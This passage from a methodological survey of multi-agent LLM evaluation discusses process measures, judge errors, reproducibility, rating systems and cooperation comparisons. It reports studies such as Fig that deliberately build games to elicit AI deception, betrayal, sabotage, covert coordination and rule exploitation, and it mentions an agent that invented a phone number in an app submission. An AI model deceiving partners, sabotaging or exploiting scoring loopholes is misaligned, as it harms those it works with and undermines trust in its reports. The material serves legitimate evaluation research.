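Earlier examples show why one scoring method is rarely enough. In the test by Kapoor and colleagues, Apple approved the agent's app, so an outcome score would have missed the phone number the agent invented. The crime counts in Emergence World depended on how long the agents lived. AgentWorld's collaboration measure describes the process, but it needs a language model to decide which actions helped.

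### Process measures in COOP²

*COOP²* (Yang, Nourzad and colleagues, 2026), a framework first released as EmCoop, measures the process without a judge. Its main environment, MA-Crafter, resembles ALEM. Agents gather resources and make tools, and the most valuable resources require better tools and several agents at once. Whenever agents try to collect something, the program checks whether enough of them were close enough (a spatial condition), acted at the same time (temporal) and had the necessary tools (dependency). For each condition, the attempt gets a deficit of

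v = 1 − min(s, 1)

where s measures how far the team met the condition. If s is the number of agents who met it divided by the number required, two agents who turn up for a three-agent job have a spatial deficit of 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. The program also logs plans, messages, interruptions and the time agents spend deciding.

Yang and colleagues compared teams that couldn't communicate, teams with a leader, and teams whose members spoke in a fixed order. The table shows averages over five runs for GPT-5.4, with the standard deviation of the score.

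| Team | Score | Steps completed | Messages | Spatial deficit | Dependency deficit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 agents, silent | 809 ± 406 | 99.8 | 0 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| 3 agents, leader | 267 ± 174 | 68.2 | 36.8 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| 3 agents, fixed order | 182 ± 85 | 54.2 | 26.8 | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| 6 agents, silent | 691 ± 304 | 68.4 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| 6 agents, leader | 230 ± 167 | 46.0 | 58.0 | 0.43 | 0.06 |
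| 6 agents, fixed order | 35 ± 15 | 21.2 | 36.6 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

Communication appears harmful when judged by the scores but helpful when judged by the deficits. Much of this conflict comes from a limit on real time. Talking took up that time, and the six agents that spoke in a fixed order completed only 21 steps. Valuable resources come late in an episode because agents must make tools first, so a team that loses two thirds of its steps loses far more than two thirds of its score. In ALEM, which limits the number of steps rather than real time, messages improved coordination.

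The deficits don't measure cooperation cleanly either, because they cover only what a team attempted. A low deficit is a good sign only if the team attempted something difficult. A team that only chops wood, for example, never lacks a tool, so its dependency deficit is zero. GPT-5.4 has a larger spatial deficit than the weaker GPT-5.4-mini (0.43 against 0.10 in silent teams of three), probably because it attempts harder jobs.

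### How Fig builds a test for a named behaviour

In most testbeds, researchers wait to see what agents do. Someone who wants to study betrayal may wait a long time, or see it only in situations too different to compare. *Fig* (Gu, Wang and Ouporov, 2026) instead starts from a description of a behaviour in ordinary language and builds games that give agents a reason to show it:

1. A language model turns the description into a definition with up to 15 sub-behaviours, and writes a rubric for recognising them.
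2. A model picks suitable games from a catalogue of 135 text games, and GPT-5.6 Sol invents new ones.
3. A model proposes changes to the rules, the opponents or what the focal agent is told. The agent must still have a reasonable way to play without the behaviour.
4. A coding agent, also based on GPT-5.6 Sol, programs the new version and writes checks that look for the behaviour in the game's records.
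5. The program plays each version with two scripted players, one that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't. It rejects the version if their actions or outcomes are identical.

Some versions also have a matched control without the change. In one auction, for example, the focal agent has 100 coins to bid on three items. The control rejects bids of 70, 70 and 0 because they add up to more than 100. Fig's version checks each bid separately and accepts them. Attempts to exploit the rules rose from 2 of 15 episodes in the control to 13 of 15 in Fig's version.

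Fig's version isn't an exact match because it also tells the agent how the altered rule works and replaces the language-model opponent with a scripted one. The comparison therefore measures the combined effect of all three changes. An agent told about the rule might also see overbidding as a legal move, so it is less certain that overbidding counts as "exploitation".

Gu and colleagues built 204 scenarios for six behaviours and ran each scenario three times with each of five models, for 3,060 episodes. The models were DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen3.8 Max Prime and Grok 4.7. They left out Claude because of refusals.

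| Behaviour | Episodes with an attempt | Scenarios with a control | Change from control, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 79.6% | 16 | +14.7 (−2.7 to 35.1) |
| Exploitation | 30.3% | 7 | +20.0 (1.1 to 44.4) |
| Deception | 54.8% | 12 | +5.9 (−4.5 to 17.6) |
| Covert coordination | 13.3% | 7 | −0.2 (−4.3 to 3.8) |
| Betrayal | 49.7% | 8 | +9.4 (−15.2 to 31.9) |
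| Sabotage | 43.1% | 10 | +16.0 (2.0 to 32.0) |
| Average | 45.2% | 60 | +10.9 (4.2 to 18.1) |

The paper's summary gives the average increase as "10.9%", but this means 10.9 percentage points. That average comes from 57 of the 60 scenarios with controls, while the 45.2% covers all scenarios with usable labels, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give the rate in unmodified games. There is fairly good evidence that Fig's changes increase attempts overall, but the evidence for individual behaviours is weak, and only the intervals for exploitation and sabotage exclude zero.

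The 45.2% rate describes these models' propensity to deceive or betray a partner under particular instructions, not how often they would do so elsewhere. Fig is designed to make this behaviour useful, and the prompt told agents to play to win. When a different prompt also urged them to explore the game's mechanics, the average on comparable episodes rose from 47.3% to 57.1%.

Fig's opponents can be scripts, language models or hybrids, in which a script makes the moves that matter for the test and a language model does the rest. Human reviewers found the scripted opponents realistic in 13 of 30 episodes and the hybrid ones in 29 of 30. Hybrids are probably more convincing, but these numbers are only a rough guide to how much. The scripted episodes came from 30 games and the hybrid ones from only six. The first two reviewers agreed barely more often than chance would predict, and a third settled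 the disputed cases.

### A transcript that could divide code and judge

Fig decides separately whether the agent attempted the behaviour, carried it out and succeeded. GPT-6 Luna judges each question from the rubric, and the code checks answer it from the game's records where they can. If M is the code's verdict and S the judge's, the combined verdict r is

r = 1 if M = 1, and otherwise r = S

If the code check is positive, the episode counts as a "yes". If it is negative, the judge decides, because code can easily miss behaviour that agents express in words. The rule can therefore turn a judge's "no" into a "yes" but never the reverse. When the judge can't decide, the episode still counts as a "yes" if the code check is positive, but is left out if it is negative. Missing verdicts have a limited effect on the average attempt rate, which would be 40.6% if they were all "no" and 53.8% if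 they were all "yes".

Gu and colleagues reproduce an episode from a betrayal scenario in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Haiku 4.5, the focal agent, trade resources. A script acts on GPT's behalf, and GPT takes over whenever the script has nothing to do. The script proposes that GPT first give two ore for one wheat, and that Haiku then give one brick for one wheat. Haiku refuses, and GPT replies that cooperation must end. A few turns later, Haiku sends the exact sentence of acceptance that the script had asked for. This triggers the script to offer the ore, even though GPT had ended the cooperation. Haiku accepts the trade and then offers the brick, writing that it should honour its commitment, so there is no betrayal.

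Suppose Haiku had kept the ore and never offered the brick. A code check that looked for the acceptance sentence, a completed first trade and no second trade would record a betrayal. But the rubric requires an established arrangement, and a judge who had read GPT's announcement might decide that none existed, while another might think Haiku's acceptance had revived the plan. Under Fig's rule, the code check takes precedence, so the episode counts as a betrayal.

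Conversely, Haiku might keep promising the brick "next turn" until the game ends. A code check for an explicit refusal would find none, so the judge would decide.

Code checks are also poor at detecting intentions. In another Fig game, the instructions are to report an instrument's current reading, but the program gives points for the previous one. A check that looks for old readings can't distinguish an agent that found the loophole from one that made a mistake.

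The rubric judge agreed with a human reviewer on 49 of 57 test episodes, or 86%. Two human reviewers agreed on 17 of 20. The judge therefore seems about as reliable as a second person, at least when scoring attempts. It was less reliable at scoring whether cooperation had succeeded, because it sometimes interpreted "mutually beneficial" to mean that the agent won the game.

### Judge errors that favour one condition

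If a judge makes the same mistakes in both conditions of an experiment, the mistakes usually obscure the difference between the conditions. Mistakes that are more common in one condition can create a false difference. In *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, Rodrigues (2026) found an error of this kind in his own earlier work and withdrew its main claim.

Three agents planned a trip, and the booking agent had instructions to use the wrong destination. In one condition the agents worked separately, and in the other each saw everything its teammates wrote. An LLM judge compared every output with six facts and flagged any contradiction. Sharing raised the rate of flagged facts from 28.9% to 55.4%, but the teammates were mostly pointing out the booking agent's error rather than repeating it. If an agent wrote that the booking was for Lisbon when the trip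 was meant to be to Barcelona, the judge counted a hallucination because the output mentioned a wrong city.

Rodrigues had three other LLM judges relabel the saved outputs, separating what an agent asserted from what it attributed to someone else. Agents asserted wrong facts 12.5% of the time when working separately and 10.4% when sharing, a difference that could easily be chance. Of 50 outputs from teammates who had seen the wrong destination, 49 attributed it to another source and none asserted it.

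A short calculation shows how large the illusion could get. The judge read eight outputs per trial, five of them from teammates. If all five mention the wrong destination and its airport, two of the six facts, the rate rises by

5/8 × 2/6 = 0.208

or 20.8 percentage points, without a single teammate believing the error. The measured rise from such reports was 20.4 points.

With Claude Opus 5.5 as the agents, the two scoring methods gave opposite results. Sharing cut the rate of asserted errors from 15.6% to 1.8%, but raised the combined rate of asserted and attributed errors from 34.5% to 57.3%. A team that relied on the original kind of judge would have rejected sharing, even though it led to fewer real errors. Language models produced all these labels, and human labels to check them are still pending.

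Judges also have trouble locating a failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced a test in which a model reads the transcript of a failed task and names the agent responsible and the step where it went wrong. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave the test to newer models. On long transcripts, which averaged 29 steps, Claude Opus 5 named the right agent 82% of the time but the right step only 36% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57% and 25%. These percentages are consistent with a set of only 28 transcripts, so the comparison between the two models is rough. Still, both usually named the wrong step, so researchers shouldn't rely on a judge alone to find where cooperation broke down.

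A model's internal activity may contain information about which step was faulty even when its answer is wrong. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of small open models, and it usually found the faulty step more often than the models did when asked. On short transcripts, the classifier was correct 48% of the time for a Qwen model whose own answers were correct 13% of the time. Nobody yet knows whether this holds for the large models that researchers use as judges.

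Adding judges has limited benefit because LLM judges can share errors, which a vote can't remove. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), which doesn't study multi-agent systems, LLM judges shared about two thirds of their errors. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that three judges ranked models very similarly. The choice of judge may therefore matter little to the rankings, but all three judges could be wrong in the same way.

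Human readers are also an imperfect standard. For *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts labelled multi-agent transcripts without knowing which model had produced them. Their agreement on whether agents had made up facts was 0.398, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The LLM judge agreed with the experts' majority vote at 0.707. A majority vote evens out differences in how strict each expert is, so it is a better target than any one reader. But when experts disagree this much, the definition of the behaviour probably needs to be improved before the judge.

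### The same run

Another team might reproduce a run's exact sequence of actions, the distribution of outcomes over many runs, or the conclusion, even with other models, prompts or judges. Reproducing one doesn't guarantee reproducing the next. An independent repeat of Rodrigues' first design produced the same hallucination rates, but the conclusion that errors were spreading had to be abandoned.

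A model's temperature controls how randomly it picks each word, but setting the temperature to zero does not make runs exactly repeatable. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of agents that worked alone on programming tasks. At temperature zero, one agent's score still varied between 18.2% and 21.4% over ten repeats. Small differences in how servers round numbers or group requests can change a word, and runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text.

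Setting the temperature to zero to make results repeatable can also understate an agent's ability. The same agent averaged 20.4% at zero and 31.4% at its recommended setting.

Researchers can hold everything except the model fixed. Seeded worlds, such as ALEM's, and scripted partners help with this. *ContractBench* (2026) also uses a simulated clock, exact model versions and a digital fingerprint of every episode, and attributes the remaining variation to the agents' own strategies. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) uses simulated tools that always return the same result for the same request. The judge can also add variation. In *MemCode* (2026), six repeats at temperature zero differed by up to 0.84 percentage points, partly because of the judge's borderline decisions.

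The only way to repeat a run exactly is to go back to its saved transcript, which can then be re-scored. Rodrigues had three judges re-score 1,832 saved outputs for $2.71. The runs behind the first version of the study can't be re-scored because the program kept only the judge's summaries.

### The same distribution of outcomes

Even if no run can be repeated exactly, the average over many runs may be stable, but a single run is a poor estimate of that average. When Bjarnason and colleagues repeated the whole benchmark ten times for each agent, each agent's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, so a reported improvement of two or three points may be luck.

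Groups of agents can vary far more. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference d between two conditions, researchers need roughly 16σ²/d² runs of each, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. In *COOP²*, adding a leader to six GPT-5.4-mini agents raised their score from 87 to 142, which Yang and colleagues describe as a gain of about 60%. The standard deviations were 35 and 89, or about 68 when pooled. Detecting a difference of 55 points would take

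16 × 68²/55² ≈ 24

runs of each kind, and they had five. The gain may be real, but these runs can't establish it.

An average also doesn't show how results are distributed. One of the programming agents solved 34.4% of tasks on a single try, 52.9% at least once in five tries, and 15.5% all five times. If every task had the same 34.4% chance of success, the last two figures would be about 88% and 0.5%, so the agent must solve some tasks nearly always and others hardly ever. Similarly, a cooperation rate of 60% could mean that every simulated village cooperates 60% of the time, or that six villages in ten always cooperate and the rest never do.

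Unlike a single run, repeated runs of the same world can also show whether a detail of a society was likely or accidental. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) describes fifty agents with fixed personalities who choose whom to talk to on three platforms. Many of the same pairs formed in separate runs, more often than chance or the agents' general sociability would explain.

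Over time, other teams may lose the ability to sample from the same distribution at all:

- **Retired models.** When a developer withdraws a model, nobody outside can run it again. Some services also use a general name for whichever version is current, so even the original team may not know what it tested. Rodrigues' logs have this problem. Models with downloadable weights avoid it, provided that researchers record the exact version.
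- **Changed scaffolds.** In the programming tests, Devstral 2 solved 63.5% of tasks with one scaffold and 34.9% with another. A new version of a scaffold can matter more than a new model, so its code belongs with the published results.
- **A changing internet.** The web pages that a live agent can read change over time, as Kapoor and colleagues warn, and may come to include published accounts of the test itself. Saved copies of web pages would help, but they turn a live test into a partly simulated one.

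### The same conclusion

Repeating one setup many times gives a precise answer about that setup. *Bias Cascade* (2026) tested whether simulated people reproduce known effects from social research. Whether they did depended on the model and the wording of the prompt, but not on the number of simulated people or how much background the model received. A team with a fixed budget would therefore do better to try several models and prompts than to simulate more people. Ye and colleagues, who made a similar point in their work on prompt formatting, ran each condition 30 times and treated each run, rather than each agent, as one observation.

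Changing the judge can reverse a conclusion even when the agents' behaviour is the same. In 40 new trials per condition, Rodrigues had two Claude models label each output. Sharing lowered the rate of asserted errors by 5.1 percentage points when both judges had to agree on an error, but raised it by 1.6 points when one judge was enough. Neither 95% interval included zero. More trials of the same kind would narrow these intervals but wouldn't resolve the contradiction.

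Rodrigues chose the judge and the counting rule beforehand, which stops researchers from picking the result they prefer. Showing which rule is right requires human labels and test cases with a known answer. Rodrigues ran one such test, comparing teams with and without planted errors, and the score for asserted errors rose as it should. But nearly all of the increase came from the booking agent, which had instructions to state the wrong values, so the test doesn't show that the judges would detect a teammate that had come to treat those values as true.

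Repeating a live test can't reproduce the same run or, in most cases, the same distribution of results. At best, others can check the conclusion, which is why Kapoor and colleagues released their full logs. They also recommend reporting costs so that other teams know what a repeat would take. Their App Store test cost about $1,000, of which only $25 was spent on building and submitting the app. Almost all the rest paid for the agent to keep checking whether Apple had replied, so a team that checked less often could repeat the work for a small fraction of the price.

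## Comparing results from different testbeds

Even a reproducible result may be hard to compare with one from another testbed. CoopEval's contracts scored 0.80, the average entry in the Concordia contest scored 0.426, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 78.9% in the study of cost-free helping. Each scale defines zero and the maximum differently, even though all three scores look like shares of a maximum.

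### Why raw scores don't line up

In CoopEval, Tewolde and colleagues scale scores so that universal defection gets 0 and universal cooperation gets 1. The Concordia contest instead set 0 and 1 at the lowest and highest scores possible in a scenario. Yadav and colleagues report output as a share of what a scripted perfect player achieves. The table applies the three methods to the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0.

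| Outcome | Points per player | CoopEval's scale | Concordia's scale | Share of a perfect pair's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both defect | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 50% |
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 100% |

Two players who never cooperate can score 0, 0.33 or 50% for the same moves, depending on the testbed's scoring scale. Perfect cooperators look mediocre on Concordia's scale because the highest score goes to a player who exploits a cooperative partner.

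The direction of an effect, the distance from a shared reference point, and the ranking of models are easier to compare than raw scores. Direction is the safest of these because each study has its own control. Removing messages lowered coordination in ALEM and increased overuse of the shared resource in GovSim, and adding them raised cooperation in Madmoun and Lahlou's Stag Hunt. The sizes of these effects cannot be averaged, but communication helped in all three studies. This is modest evidence, since three effects with random directions would all agree one time in four. In *COOP²*, teams that communicated scored much lower. Talking used up limited real time there but no playing time in the other three studies, which may explain the difference.

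A reference point helps only if it means the same thing in both testbeds. In the study where agents lose nothing by helping, the scripted program scores close to the maximum the rules allow, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro beat ALEM's scripted policy on the Hard setting. Reaching 90% of the scripted score is therefore a different achievement in each testbed. Low reference points are usually easier to match across testbeds than high ones, since any team can run an agent that acts at random or always defects.

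### Rankings depend on who else is playing

A ranking can change with the opponents even if the game stays the same, though it seems to avoid the problem of scale. The table shows what two simple strategies earn against three kinds of partner over ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs above.

| Strategy | Partner always cooperates | Partner plays tit-for-tat | Partner always defects |
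|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 30 | 12 | 10 |
| Tit-for-tat | 20 | 20 | 9 |

Constant defection wins by 30 to 20 among unconditional cooperators. Among tit-for-tat players it earns 3 points once and 1 point in each of the nine rounds after that, so it loses by 12 to 20. If a share x of the partners always cooperate and the rest play tit-for-tat, the two strategies tie when

30x + 12(1 − x) = 20

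which gives x = 4/9. An evaluator whose pool contains more than 44% unconditional cooperators will rank the defector first, and one with fewer will rank it second.

The rankings of real models also depend on the mix of opponents. Tewolde and colleagues simulate users switching to models that earn more. At every step, the simulation multiplies each model's share of the population by e^(0.1 × payoff), then rescales the shares to add up to 1. In one run of the public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B fell from second-best when all six models were equally common to second-worst after the shares had adjusted, although only the mix of opponents had changed.

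### Elo, TrueSkill and deviation ratings

Rating systems try to summarise many matches in one number per agent. Elo, which comes from chess, predicts the score of agent A against agent B as

E = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are their ratings. After the game, A's rating changes by K(S − E), where S is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss, and K sets the size of the steps. With K at 32, a favourite who is 200 points ahead gains about 8 points by winning and drops about 24 by losing.

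Rating differences are meaningful only within one pool of players. The winner of the Concordia contest finished with a rating of 1561, and Claude Haiku 4.5 has a rating of 1562 in the bluffing game that Pechon-Elkins and Chun audited. We can't infer anything from how close these ratings are, because the two never played each other and the usual starting value of 1500 is a convention.

Detecting small rating differences within a pool also takes many games. A gap of 50 points corresponds to winning 57.2% of the time, and Pechon-Elkins and Chun calculate that detecting it between two models with their method takes 356 games. They had 10 to 18 per pairing, though pooling opponents made each model's overall rating more precise. Their first release updated the ratings one game at a time, so the results depended on the order of the games. They now use the Bradley-Terry method, which assumes a similar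 formula for the chance of winning but fits all the games at once.

The audit gives an extreme example of how opponents affect ratings. In the bluffing game, the program had silently replaced some models' answers, and wins over those models raised the other models' ratings by 43 to 176 points. The original records showed a gap of 626 points between the best and worst of all the models. After Pechon-Elkins and Chun removed the invalid data, the gap among the remaining models was 136 points.

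Ratings based on wins have a deeper problem in mixed-motive games. In the table above, constant defection earns 12 points against tit-for-tat, which earns 9. A win-based rating records this as a win for the defector, although two tit-for-tat players would have earned 20 each. With three players the result can reverse. If two tit-for-tat players and a constant defector meet and each pair plays ten rounds, the defector gets 12 + 12 = 24 points, while each of the others gets 9 + 20 = 29.

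TrueSkill extends the idea behind Elo to games with teams or more than two players. It describes each agent's skill by a bell curve that starts with a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 25/3. The initial estimate is therefore very uncertain, with a 95% range from about 9 to 41. A surprising result moves the mean further than an expected one, and the curve narrows as evidence accumulates.

Tewolde and colleagues use deviation ratings alongside average payoffs. These ratings can be explained with an imaginary adviser who tells each user which model to send into the game, drawing the combination at random from a known distribution. The distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no user would do better on average by ignoring the adviser and always sending one particular model. The method looks for the equilibrium in which users would lose the most by such a switch, and rates a model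 highly if they would lose little by switching to it.

One advantage is that adding copies of a model doesn't change the ranking, as it can when models are ranked by average score. In rock-paper-scissors, if a draw counts as half a win, each move averages 0.5 against an even mix of the three. If someone enters a second copy of rock, paper's average rises to 0.625 and paper takes first place. This mattered for CoopEval because two of its six entries were Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without.

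The choice of method matters a good deal in CoopEval's public goods game with contracts:

| Model | Average payoff | Payoff after users switch | Average rank by deviation rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 1.78 | 1.47 | 3.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | 1.64 | 1.50 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 1.61 | 1.46 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4o | 1.26 | 1.36 | 5.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.15 | 2.7 |

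Claude is last by average payoff and joint first by deviation rating. A likely reason is that partners who took advantage of it count for less in the equilibrium than in a simple average. With only three repeats, Claude's payoffs are very uncertain, but more data wouldn't make the columns agree in general, because they measure different things. The first column is more useful to a user who expects to meet a random mix of today's models, and the others are more useful to one who expects everybody to choose carefully.

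### What the MindGames ratings measured

*MindGames* closely examines what such ratings measure. The competition received 944 agents from 76 teams, rated them with TrueSkill and kept the records of 29,571 games. For the final stage, the organisers froze the entries and reset the ratings. One division allowed only open models with fewer than 9 billion parameters, and the other allowed any model.

The agents played four games. In Colonel Blotto, two players secretly divide troops among three battlefields. In a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, agents exchange messages and then decide separately whether to cooperate with each opponent. In Codenames, one member of each team gives one-word clues to help a partner find the team's words on a board. In Secret Mafia, two of six players belong to a hidden mafia, and the others try to vote them out.

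| Game | Final-stage games with an error | What the program does with an invalid move |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0% | Replaces it with cooperation |
| Colonel Blotto | 8.5% | Allows one retry, then ends the game |
| Codenames | 38.6% | Ends the game at once |
| Secret Mafia | 50.3% | Corrects some errors; for others, allows one retry before a forfeit |

The organisers conclude that rankings in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Colonel Blotto mostly reflect strategy, while rankings in Codenames reflect a mix of strategy and the ability to follow the rules. In Secret Mafia, they conclude, agents rank highly mainly by surviving other agents' mistakes. The evidence for Secret Mafia is strong. The top agent in the small-model division made an error in 4 of its 130 games, while its opponents made errors in 129, and 61 games ended because an opponent forfeited. Games that ended early lasted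 fewer than three turns on average, compared with 8 to 12 for a full game, which left agents little time to deceive each other.

The 0% recorded for the Prisoner's Dilemma deserves more suspicion. The organisers acknowledge that it is partly a result of their program, which turns every invalid answer into cooperation. The program that Pechon-Elkins and Chun audited turned empty answers into defection. An agent that often failed to answer would therefore appear to cooperate often in the first testbed and defect often in the second. The MindGames logs keep the original text of invalid moves, so researchers can check how often agents gave invalid answers.

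Scoring also changed the dilemma. At the end of a match, whoever has the most points receives +1 and everyone else receives −1. If all three players tie, their rewards are the same whether they cooperated or defected throughout. An agent with a high rating in this game tends to finish ahead, but it may not make a group better off.

For three teams, *MindGames* gives final ratings of the same small-model agents in three of the games:

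| Team | Colonel Blotto | Prisoner's Dilemma | Codenames |
|---|---|---|---|
| In2AI | 36.8 | 39.3 | 26.6 |
| STARS | 31.8 | 25.1 | 23.5 |
| RLGaming | 29.8 | 19.3 | 28.2 |

The three teams finished in the same order in the first two games but not in Codenames. Two random orderings of three teams would agree one time in six, so the match between the first two games proves little. STARS came last in Codenames partly because it lost 17 of its 69 games by giving illegal clues, compared with 4 for In2AI and 6 for RLGaming.

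Ratings from the small-model and unrestricted divisions aren't comparable either, because their entries played in different pools. In Secret Mafia, the best small-model entry has a rating of 27.2 and the best unrestricted entry has 13.9. Even within a pool, results depended on the measure. Several small-model entries had good ratings but total rewards close to zero, because their wins and losses nearly cancelled out.

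To make later results comparable, the organisers have released a fixed set of opponents, three for the first three games and four for Secret Mafia. A new agent plays a set schedule against them, including 36 games of the Prisoner's Dilemma and 96 of Secret Mafia, with a balanced mix of roles because the mafia side wins more often. The opponents' ratings stay frozen. Keeping the population constant avoids the problem in the tit-for-tat example. But all the opponents are small models from 2025, so a strong current model might beat them nearly every time, and the results would then be of little use for comparing it with other strong models.

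### An apparent clash over cooperation

The recent models in CoopEval almost always defected in single-round games. In the audit's repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, models cooperated 89% to 95% of the time. In Fig, models attempted cooperation in 79.6% of episodes. The differences between these results don't by themselves show that any of the studies is wrong.

| | CoopEval without mechanisms | The audit | Fig |
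|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as cooperation | Choosing the cooperative action | Choosing the cooperative action, valid answers only | At least one step towards a mutually beneficial outcome |
| Unit | Move | Move | Episode |
| Rounds | 1 | 15, total not announced | Varies by game |
| Messages | None | Before every decision | In some games |
| Models | Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and others | GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and others | GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and others |

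The number of rounds probably explains most of the gap between CoopEval and the audit. When CoopEval repeated its Prisoner's Dilemma with the same models, cooperation rose from about 10% to 77% of moves. These shares are calculated from the average payoffs, which were 1.10 in a single round and 1.77 with repetition. Each cooperative move adds 1 point to the pair's total, so the average payoff equals 1 plus the share of moves that are cooperative. GPT-4o made most of the cooperative moves in the single-round version.

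The audit uses different payoffs from CoopEval (5, 3, 1 and 0), but the basic incentive is the same. In both, against a partner who responds to defection by defecting in every later round, cooperating scores at least as well as defecting if the chance of another round is at least one half.

The rest of the gap, from 77% to about 90%, could come from the messages, the models or the way of counting. The three cooperation figures come from entirely different sets of models. Pechon-Elkins and Chun excluded empty answers, which the program had filled in as defections. Including them would have lowered the cooperation rate to as low as 76%, almost the same as CoopEval's 77%, but only by coincidence. CoopEval also gives later rounds less weight, because a game with an 80% chance of continuing after each round is less likely to reach them. If two players cooperated for the first 5 of 15 rounds and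 never again, an ordinary average would be 33%, and CoopEval's would be 70%.

**Definition.** Fig's figure measures something else. Gu and colleagues count an episode if the agent takes any step towards cooperation, even one that fails. Suppose an agent cooperates on a random 10% of its moves in a 15-round game. The chance that it cooperates at least once is

1 − 0.9¹⁵ = 79%

CoopEval's single-round rate of about 10% would thus become nearly the same as Fig's 79.6% without any change in behaviour. This shows how much the two definitions differ, but it doesn't explain the 79.6%, because Fig's games aren't all 15 rounds long and agents don't choose at random.

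Testbeds give models different instructions. CoopEval told models to maximise their own points, which makes defection the best choice in a single round. Fig told them to "play to win the game", in scenarios that Gu and colleagues had built to make cooperation useful. The wording may matter as much as the content. Ye and colleagues found that changing from bullet points to prose shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by 75 percentage points.

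The results are therefore compatible, but they don't show how much each difference contributed. Only the effect of repetition was measured by direct comparison, within CoopEval. Measuring the other effects would require changing one factor at a time with the same models.

### How little a handful of models can show

Many papers compare two rankings of models by calculating a correlation, which runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical orders. Yadav and colleagues reported that more capable models were no more cooperative, based on a correlation of 0.16 between eight models' scores on a popular leaderboard and their output in the world where agents lose nothing by helping.

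The usual way to get a 95% interval is Fisher's transformation, which stretches the scale so that the uncertainty is roughly the same everywhere. For a correlation r over n models, the interval on the stretched scale is

artanh(r) ± 1.96/√(n − 3)

Here artanh(0.16) is 0.161 and 1.96/√5 is 0.877, so the interval runs from −0.715 to 1.038. Converted back to correlations, the interval is −0.61 to 0.78. The data are consistent with more capable models being much less cooperative, much more cooperative or no different. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5, the study would have needed about 29 models. That number assumes the models are independent, but several of the eight came from the same developer.

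Pechon-Elkins and Chun had too few models to establish whether ratings in two of the games were related. Their first release reported a correlation of −0.95, which suggested that models better at understanding a partner were worse at bluffing. They withdrew the claim after removing invalid answers, which left only four models with usable ratings in both games and a correlation of −0.36, with an interval from −0.96 to 0.85. Four models can be ranked in 24 orders, so two unrelated rankings would match perfectly or be perfectly reversed with probability 2/24, or 8.3%. Even those results would not have passed the usual 5% threshold for significance.

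The same caution applies to claims that a simple game predicts, or fails to predict, behaviour in a rich environment, because a study with six models can easily produce a strong correlation in either direction by chance.

### Matching people in total but not individually

Human behaviour is an attractive reference point because researchers can, in principle, put people into any testbed. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents the same rules, payoffs and networks as an earlier experiment with people. Each participant played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with several neighbours at once. Mutual cooperation earned 7 points per neighbour, defecting against a cooperator earned 10, and every other outcome earned nothing. The researchers called the two actions "GREEN" and "BROWN" in the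 prompts to make models less likely to recognise the game.

The researchers tried nine open models and picked a version of Llama 4 because its average cooperation came closest to that of people. Everyone had four neighbours in one network, a regular lattice, and between 2 and 16 in the other. In half the conditions, the program reshuffled the neighbours every round. The table shows average cooperation, with the standard deviation across individuals in brackets.

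| Network | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lattice, fixed neighbours | 0.37 (0.17) | 0.29 (0.07) |
| Uneven, fixed neighbours | 0.41 (0.16) | 0.31 (0.15) |
| Lattice, reshuffled | 0.29 (0.21) | 0.24 (0.05) |
| Uneven, reshuffled | 0.32 (0.21) | 0.36 (0.09) |

The totals match only roughly, and some of the match comes from choosing the best of nine models. Cooperation among the agents followed the same general course as among people, falling early and then levelling off. But in three of the four conditions, individual agents differed from one another far less than people did.

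In one case, people and agents differed even in the direction of an effect. When their neighbours were reshuffled, people cooperated less on both networks, while agents cooperated less on the lattice but more on the uneven network. The agents' figures come from single runs, so this reversal might not appear again in repeated runs.

The agents also followed different rules from people. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues looked at how likely participants were to cooperate given what their neighbours had just done. After cooperating, agents on the fixed lattice typically differed from people by about 40 percentage points in their probability of cooperating again. After defecting, they responded to cooperative neighbours in the opposite direction to people. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players who chose at random reduced these differences but didn't remove them.

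Such differences matter when the setting changes. If a policy made some people's neighbours more cooperative, the simulation could predict the wrong response even though its average was about right beforehand. Two testbeds with similar cooperation rates could also give different results after a change. Before assuming that they measure the same thing, researchers should check whether the agents respond similarly to a partner's defection, a greater temptation to defect or a shorter game.

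### A design that would allow comparison

A cleaner comparison would use the same models, scaffold and incentives throughout and add richness one step at a time. Two agents sharing a lake could serve as the example:

| Step | What the designers add |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: one round of the payoff table |
| 2 | More rounds, with no announced end |
| 3 | A story about two fishing crews |
| 4 | Conversation between rounds |
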